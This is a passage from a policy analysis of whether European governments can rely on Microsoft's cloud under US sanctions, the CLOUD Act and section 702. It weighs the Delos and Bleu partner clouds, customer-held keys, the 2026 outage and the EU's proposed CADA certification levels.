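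*National Cloud Providers Announce Increased Cooperation* (2025), from Arvato Systems, the company that operates Delos's platform, describes the agreement as a "theoretical safeguard" whose practical conditions are still undefined. Felix Gerdes, the cloud architect who wrote it, expects a complete migration to take so much time and effort that it is probably unrealistic unless the old systems stay available long enough. Delos also offers only some of Microsoft's services, so a ministry might have to rebuild part of its software before moving.

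Gerdes also raises a security problem. A large cloud gets much of its protection by detecting a new kind of attack in one part of the world and automatically blocking it elsewhere. A European copy cut off from the global system would lose this protection just when a political crisis made attacks more likely.

Arvato would earn money if customers moved to Delos early, and Gerdes suggests Delos as a destination for planned exits. But he is also casting doubt on an arrangement his own company would help carry out, which makes his criticism more believable. Microsoft could fairly answer that US sanctions often allow some weeks for winding down business, and that an imperfect fallback for email and documents is much better than none. That seems right for a small agency with simple needs, but Delos was built for German public bodies and would probably lack the capacity if ministries from several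 countries moved to it in the same month.

US law might also prevent Microsoft from handing over the code. Sanctions generally forbid indirect services as well as direct ones, so giving Delos the code to keep a sanctioned ministry online could violate them. Export controls apply to software as well as chips. Microsoft hasn't explained publicly how it would deal with either.

The fallback depends heavily on when Microsoft hands over the code and the rights to use it. If a partner already has a current copy of the code, an irrevocable licence and staff who have practised with it, Microsoft has nothing left to hand over when it is ordered to suspend services. If the code is in a Swiss repository to which Microsoft holds the keys, someone at Microsoft has to unlock it and may be legally forbidden to do so. Microsoft's promise that it "will provide" the necessary rights doesn't specify which arrangement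 applies. The original wording also tied the fallback to a court requiring Microsoft to suspend services, but sanctions can take effect without a court order. The agreement with Delos fixed that, and SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025) explicitly mentions sanctions.

SAP is also exposed to American pressure, since it sells a great deal of software in the United States. A US administration willing to sanction a European government could also threaten to sanction companies that helped that government evade the sanctions. SAP would then have to weigh its American business against one group of customers at home.

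### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague has already experienced something like a cut-off. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against the court and its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

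Microsoft denied that it had ever ceased or suspended its services to the court, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. The two accounts are largely compatible, since the court kept its email while Khan lost his, but they leave unclear whether Microsoft disconnected him or the court did so to protect everyone else's service.

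The dispute shows that sanctions on one person can end that person's use of a Microsoft service without a judge ruling on it. It doesn't show that Washington cut off a whole institution. Nor does it show that Microsoft broke its promise, because the clause wasn't in any contract until September 2025 and the court isn't on the list of customers who have it. If sanctions next targeted a minister in a government on that list, Microsoft could argue that the loss of one mailbox doesn't amount to a suspension of services to that government.

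### The June 2026 ban on foreign users

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from Mythos and Fable, the most advanced models of the American developer Anthropic, on national security grounds. Anthropic abruptly suspended access to both models worldwide, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. The company probably had no quick way to check its users' nationality. The administration lifted the ban later that month.

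This looked like an export control, because it concerned who may have a technology, but it worked as a cut-off for customers. They lost access to the models from one day to the next, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working.

The episode weakens the assumption that the US government would spare its allies, since the ban applied to foreign nationals in general. Anthropic suspended the service first, and the ban ended within three weeks, too soon for most lawsuits to make progress. Even if Microsoft had been in the same position and sued on the first day, its customers might have lost the service for just as long.

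But the order applied to two new models from another company, not to email, databases or hospital records. A government willing to pause a powerful new model may still be unwilling to shut down an ally's tax office. It is also unclear whether Microsoft's commitment would cover such a ban. A ministry that used a banned model through Microsoft's cloud would lose the model, but the cloud operations would continue.

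Two members of the European Parliament drew broader conclusions. Christophe Grudler said that the United States holds "a real 'kill-switch'" over essential technologies and is more than willing to use it. Aura Salla said that Europe can't keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. Salla's claim is better supported, because one short ban proves that the power exists but is much weaker evidence of how readily Washington would use it again.

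The US State Department answered in a cable dated 16 July, in which Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told its diplomats to push back against talk of a kill switch. "There is no government 'magic button,'" the department wrote. It argued that pausing narrow uses, or requiring 30 days of testing before a release, is not a kill switch, but didn't mention Anthropic or the ban.

The European complaint was about Washington's legal power to order a cut-off, and the cable gives no reason to think that this power is small. The cable is literally correct that no official in Washington can turn off a European datacentre directly. The government has to instruct the company, which leaves room for lawyers, delay and negotiation. But "pausing narrow uses" understates an order that took a company's best models away from users everywhere.

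Elsewhere in the cable, Rubio told diplomats to oppose "so-called 'digital sovereignty'" measures, such as rules that require local data storage or restrict American firms' access to a market, and to describe efforts to build rival AI from the ground up as a waste of money. Smith had told his Brussels audience that Microsoft would adapt to whatever European governments decided. The cable made things harder for Microsoft because European buyers now hear conflicting messages from the company and the US government, which can give it orders.

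### The outage of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, an outage of nearly 24 hours left millions of people in 74 countries without Outlook and Teams, Microsoft's email and meeting programs. Euronews' *Microsoft-Ausfall* (2026) attributes it to a server problem, and no government ordered it. EU leaders were meeting in Dublin that day for their first summit on AI, and many of the officials there lost their email, according to *Microsoft outage revives Europe's sovereignty push* (Stan, 2026).

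Salla responded that Europe had handed too much of its digital infrastructure to companies from outside the EU. The outage is poor evidence for that, because a continent that relied on one European company for its email would face the same disruption when that company's servers failed. Sebastian Toffaletti of the Digital SME Alliance, a lobby group for smaller technology companies, made a better argument when he blamed reliance on a few giant companies of any kind.

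The outage showed roughly what the first day of a cut-off would be like, but it is not evidence of whether Microsoft would keep its promise, which covers government orders and not faults. The fallback through Delos is designed for legal restrictions, so it was no help in a technical failure. Johannes Schätzl, a German Social Democrat, proposed that buyers measure sovereignty by whether they can keep working through an outage like this one. A ministry that could do so, because it had a second email system from another supplier and its staff had practised using it, would also be fairly well prepared for the first days of an American order, whatever happened in court.

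## Whether US law can reach data in Microsoft's sovereign products

A ministry would notice if its service stopped, but it might never learn that American prosecutors had copied a mailbox. The CLOUD Act covers whatever data Microsoft possesses or controls. If the health ministry in the earlier bribery example were European, what the prosecutor got from a warrant for its purchasing officer's mailbox would therefore depend on how the ministry had set up its email.

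| Arrangement | Who runs it | Who holds the keys | What Microsoft could have to produce | What dependence remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud with the EU Data Boundary | Microsoft | Microsoft | The whole mailbox, readable | Microsoft for everything |
| The same cloud with customer-held keys | Microsoft | The ministry or a third party it trusts | Encrypted files, plus whatever the running service can read | Microsoft for everything except the root key |
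| Azure Local, disconnected | The ministry | The ministry | Licence and support records, but no mailbox | Microsoft's updates, American chips |
| Bleu (France) and Delos (Germany) | A French or German company | That company or the ministry | Probably nothing from the mailbox | Microsoft's software and updates |

### The public cloud, with and without the customer's own keys

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's arrangement for storing and processing European customers' data within the EU and the European Free Trade Association, which includes Switzerland and Norway. It has covered the core services since January 2024, and Microsoft added data from technical support early in 2025. The boundary determines where data is kept, but location doesn't affect whether a US warrant can reach it. Microsoft also offers a "lockbox", through which a customer approves access before Microsoft's staff open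 its data, but this covers only support work, so a customer can't use it to veto a court order.

Encryption helps more. A cloud service typically encrypts stored data with one key and then encrypts that key with another, the root key. Customers have long been able to control the root key inside Microsoft's key vault. They can now keep it in hardware they own or with a trusted third party, according to Singal (2026), in *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow*. This is an Azure feature, so a ministry would need to check that it also covers its mailboxes. If it does, and the ministry disconnects the hardware, Microsoft can't read the files it still holds.

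The ministry's email would then stop working too. Microsoft's software needs readable text to search a mailbox, filter spam, scan an attachment for viruses or let Copilot summarise a discussion, so the service has the customer's hardware unlock the data and then works on the decrypted messages. Backups are different, because the ministry can encrypt the files before uploading them. A customer-held key therefore protects an archive very well but a working mailbox much less well, since a court could order Microsoft to copy the messages while its software can read them.

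Courts have not settled whether they could also make Microsoft change its software to capture keys or messages. In 2016 the FBI got a court order for Apple to write software that would help unlock an iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so no higher court ruled on the question.

Microsoft's technical answer is confidential computing, which processes data inside a sealed environment that only the customer controls. Microsoft says that even it cannot get in. This approach suits software that a ministry runs itself on rented machines, such as a program for analysing patient records. It is less useful for an email service that Microsoft runs, because the service has to read the messages.

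### Disconnected servers and partner clouds

With Azure Local, the ministry runs Microsoft's software on its own servers and can disconnect them from Microsoft completely. The prosecutor would then have to ask the ministry's government for the mailbox, normally under a treaty on legal assistance. He might still get the messages the officer sent to the drug company, because they are also in the company's mailbox, which may well be in Microsoft's public cloud.

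In return for this protection, the ministry's staff have to run the servers, bring in security updates and buy enough chips for any AI they want to use. The email product, Microsoft 365 Local, links to a customer's own Exchange mail servers and was still in preview for approved customers in October 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*. If the ministry reconnects its system, a warrant can again reach whatever it sends to Microsoft.

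Bleu, a joint venture of the French companies Capgemini and Orange, offers Azure and Microsoft 365 under French control. Delos, an SAP subsidiary, does the same in Germany. If Microsoft can't log in to these systems, it has no customer data to hand over. A prosecutor might argue that Microsoft "controls" the data because it supplies every update, but this argument seems weak, because being able to change a program is different from having its users' files.

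Microsoft's partners may be easier to target. SAP, Capgemini and Orange all do business in the United States, so the CLOUD Act may apply to them, as it does to OVHcloud. A prosecutor could serve the warrant on SAP, and a court would then have to decide whether SAP controls mailboxes belonging to the customers of a separate German subsidiary. Delos and Bleu make the warrant much harder to enforce but don't give complete legal immunity.

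### The additions of October 2026

Microsoft announced more controls in Paris on 20 October 2026. They differ in whether they prevent access, supervise it or only record it:

- Data Guardian supervises. A European partner oversees Microsoft engineers' remote logins to the live systems of customers in the EU and EFTA.
- Production Touch Ledger records. It logs that access in a form that nobody can alter without detection.
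- Customer-held master keys prevent Microsoft from reading stored data, but not data that a running service has unlocked.
- Offline AI tools prevent access, because the data never reaches Microsoft. Foundry Local runs AI models on the customer's hardware, and GitHub Enterprise Local lets programmers use an AI assistant there. Stanciuc reported that both would become generally available in November.

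Data Guardian should be quite effective against a careless or dishonest engineer. It is less useful against a warrant, because the court's order binds Microsoft as a company even if a partner disapproves. The ministry could at least learn from the ledger afterwards that someone had been in its systems. But American judges can order a provider to keep a warrant secret for a time, so a ministry should ask whether the ledger would show access made under such an order.

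### Microsoft's right to object

Microsoft promises to challenge any government demand for the data of European public bodies and companies where it has a legal basis to do so, and to pay compensation if it discloses data in violation of EU law. It overstated its rights under the CLOUD Act in April 2025, when it said that the 2018 law, which it credited to its own litigation, "guarantees our right to object" to US demands that conflict with EU law.

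The act gives a provider 14 days after receiving an order to ask the court to modify or cancel it. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor resident in the United States and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The judge then weighs several factors. EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026) lists the interests of both governments, the provider's ties to the United States, the importance of the evidence and whether a less damaging alternative exists.

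A government qualifies only if it has a data-access agreement with the United States under the act and gives providers similar rights to object. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but the EU doesn't. The US and the EU have been negotiating on and off since 2019, and Propp wrote in June 2026 that the talks had stalled under the second Trump administration. Microsoft therefore can't use the special challenge to cite EU law in protecting a French or German ministry's data.

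Microsoft can still make the older argument from comity, the practice by which judges take another country's laws and interests into account. The CLOUD Act expressly preserves this argument for cases that the special challenge doesn't cover, but judges have a lot of discretion in applying comity. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held, in a civil case involving the French aircraft maker Aérospatiale, that a French law against handing over evidence did not deprive American courts of the power to order its disclosure.

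Microsoft's best European argument would be Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Under this article, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is recognized in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The article leaves open other lawful grounds for a transfer, but it still gives Microsoft a substantial argument before an American judge, since a breach can bring a large fine and prosecutors could seek the evidence through the treaty instead. The judge could still enforce the warrant, so for European customers the word "guarantees" means only that Microsoft has a right to argue against it.

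### The Carniaux testimony and foreign-intelligence surveillance

Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement on 10 June 2025. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. The question concerned data that public bodies entrust to Microsoft through UGAP, the state's purchasing agency. According to the Senate's record, he answered that he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened.

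The first half of the answer describes the law. The second half suggests that the risk for an ordinary French public body has been small so far, but this is hard to check from outside. Microsoft regularly publishes totals of the demands it receives from police and courts, but the totals don't name customers, so a ministry can't use them to find out whether any demand concerned its own mailboxes.

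Carniaux also might not have known about every demand. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies make American providers help collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the general procedures but not the individual targets, and the agencies don't have to suspect a target of a crime. A minister who negotiates with Washington is much more likely to be a target than a purchasing officer. The orders are secret, and a lawyer in Paris would probably not hear of them. US law lets companies publish the number they receive only in broad ranges. Providers can't use the CLOUD Act's special challenge against these orders, but they can contest them before the special court.

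The technical protections work much as they do against a warrant, because Microsoft can't hand over a mailbox it doesn't have. But intelligence agencies can also break into systems, and a small ministry that runs its own servers badly may be easier to spy on than Microsoft.

### How the proposed EU law would grade these products

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) on 3 June 2026. The act would require public bodies to buy cloud services at one of four levels. Propp gives the Commission's estimates of how many public contracts would need each level.

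- Level 1, about 70% of contracts. The provider has an establishment in the EU, keeps data there and assesses its own compliance. If it is under foreign control, it must guarantee that its home country doesn't make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them.
- Level 2, about 20%. An independent auditor checks that no foreign government can get the data, disrupt the service or make the provider enforce foreign sanctions.
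- Level 3, under 10%. The provider is free of foreign control and its staff are EU citizens. It may use foreign software if auditors can inspect the source code of the parts that matter for security, and if it has a plan for replacing them.
- Level 4, about 1%, mainly defence. No foreign country or company has effective control over how the software develops.

The criteria leave out hardware, so even a level 4 service could run on American chips that need an export licence.

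Microsoft's public cloud could probably reach level 1 with some changes. The EU Data Boundary includes Switzerland and Norway, but CADA requires data to stay in the EU unless the customer asks otherwise. Propp also sees a possible conflict with US rules on reporting software flaws.

Level 2 looks very difficult for Microsoft to meet, even if customers hold the encryption keys. The draft's indicative list of audit evidence includes proof that a foreign-controlled provider is unable to comply with a request for customer data, "including encrypted data", and Microsoft could still hand over encrypted files. Microsoft would also have to show that US sanctions couldn't bind the service.

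Azure Local is harder to place because the levels apply to providers of cloud services, and a ministry that runs its own servers may not be buying a cloud service. If a European company ran Azure Local for the ministry, level 3 might be possible. Level 3 is also the best fit for Bleu and Delos, and the draft notes that joint ventures with foreign companies can qualify. Auditors would still have to examine the supply contracts with Microsoft closely, because a very long-term contract combined with structural links can count as control. None of these products could reach level 4 while Microsoft develops the software.

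A company under foreign control could also reach level 3 if the Commission approved its home country. The draft sets six conditions for the country:

- an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately
- no power over providers that conflicts with EU limits on foreign access to non-personal data
- no power to make them disrupt a service or enforce its sanctions, unless EU or national law accepts the measure
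- no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology
- an open market for EU cloud services
- equivalent access to its public contracts

The second, third and fourth conditions correspond closely to the powers to obtain data, stop a service and withhold technology. The United States has an adequacy decision for commercial data transfers, but its CLOUD Act, sanctions law and export controls all seem to count against it. Microsoft is therefore unlikely to reach level 3 under its own name unless US law changes or the Commission interprets the conditions generously. However, an authority could exceptionally buy below the required level if no adequate alternative existed. Propp thinks this could allow purchases from the big American providers.

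### SecNumCloud and Bleu

France already has stricter rules. The 2022 version of SecNumCloud, a certification from the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, includes criteria for immunity from foreign laws such as the CLOUD Act and section 702. It limits non-EU shareholders to 24% each and 39% together, whereas CADA would have auditors judge control case by case. French law requires state projects with sensitive data to use a service with such immunity, according to *The EU’s Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

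The firm names Bleu and S3NS, a French company that runs Google's technology, as examples of companies that ANSSI has qualified. A qualification covers particular services, lasts three years and depends on annual audits, so a ministry should check that the exact service is on ANSSI's list before signing a contract.

Hogan Lovells notes that ANSSI itself has acknowledged the limits of certifying companies that depend on American technology. SecNumCloud's ownership rules make it much harder for a US court to reach the data, but Bleu still needs Microsoft's updates. SecNumCloud allows that dependence, as CADA's level 3 would.

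### The US reply and CADA's progress

Rubio followed his July cable with a memo on 23 November 2026 that told American diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act. They have until 19 December to raise the law with foreign officials and challenge policies that could exclude American companies from government contracts, according to International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026). The memo cites France's SecNumCloud certification, the EU's draft CADA and debates in Malaysia. *Marco Rubio Tells Diplomats to Push for US Cloud Firms’ Access* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports Rubio's warning that SecNumCloud and CADA could bar US firms from some government cloud contracts.

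Rubio wrote that the act "should not be conflated with China's data access rules", in a passage EconoTimes quotes from Reuters. This is a fair point about the warrant in the bribery case, because an American judge has to find probable cause that a crime took place and Microsoft can fight the warrant in an independent court. But it doesn't apply to section 702, where no judge reviews the individual target. It also doesn't address the European complaint that a foreign court can decide what happens to a ministry's records without asking the ministry's government. The Dutch government acted on that complaint when it blocked an American company's purchase of the firm that operates the national ID system, citing the CLOUD Act.

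Rubio's suspicion of protectionism has some basis too. According to Propp, OVHcloud has estimated that it needs 15% of Europe's public-sector procurement closed to foreign competitors to reach a competitive size. Levels 3 and 4 together would cover at most about 11% of contracts. European providers therefore have a commercial reason to exaggerate the legal exposure, though that doesn't make it less real.

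CADA is still a European Commission proposal and needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The Council is aiming for adoption in the last quarter of 2027. The draft then gives governments a year to assess which activities need which level, and up to 12 months to move any service that falls short. Even if the negotiations run on time, the ministry could lawfully keep its current email service until late 2029.
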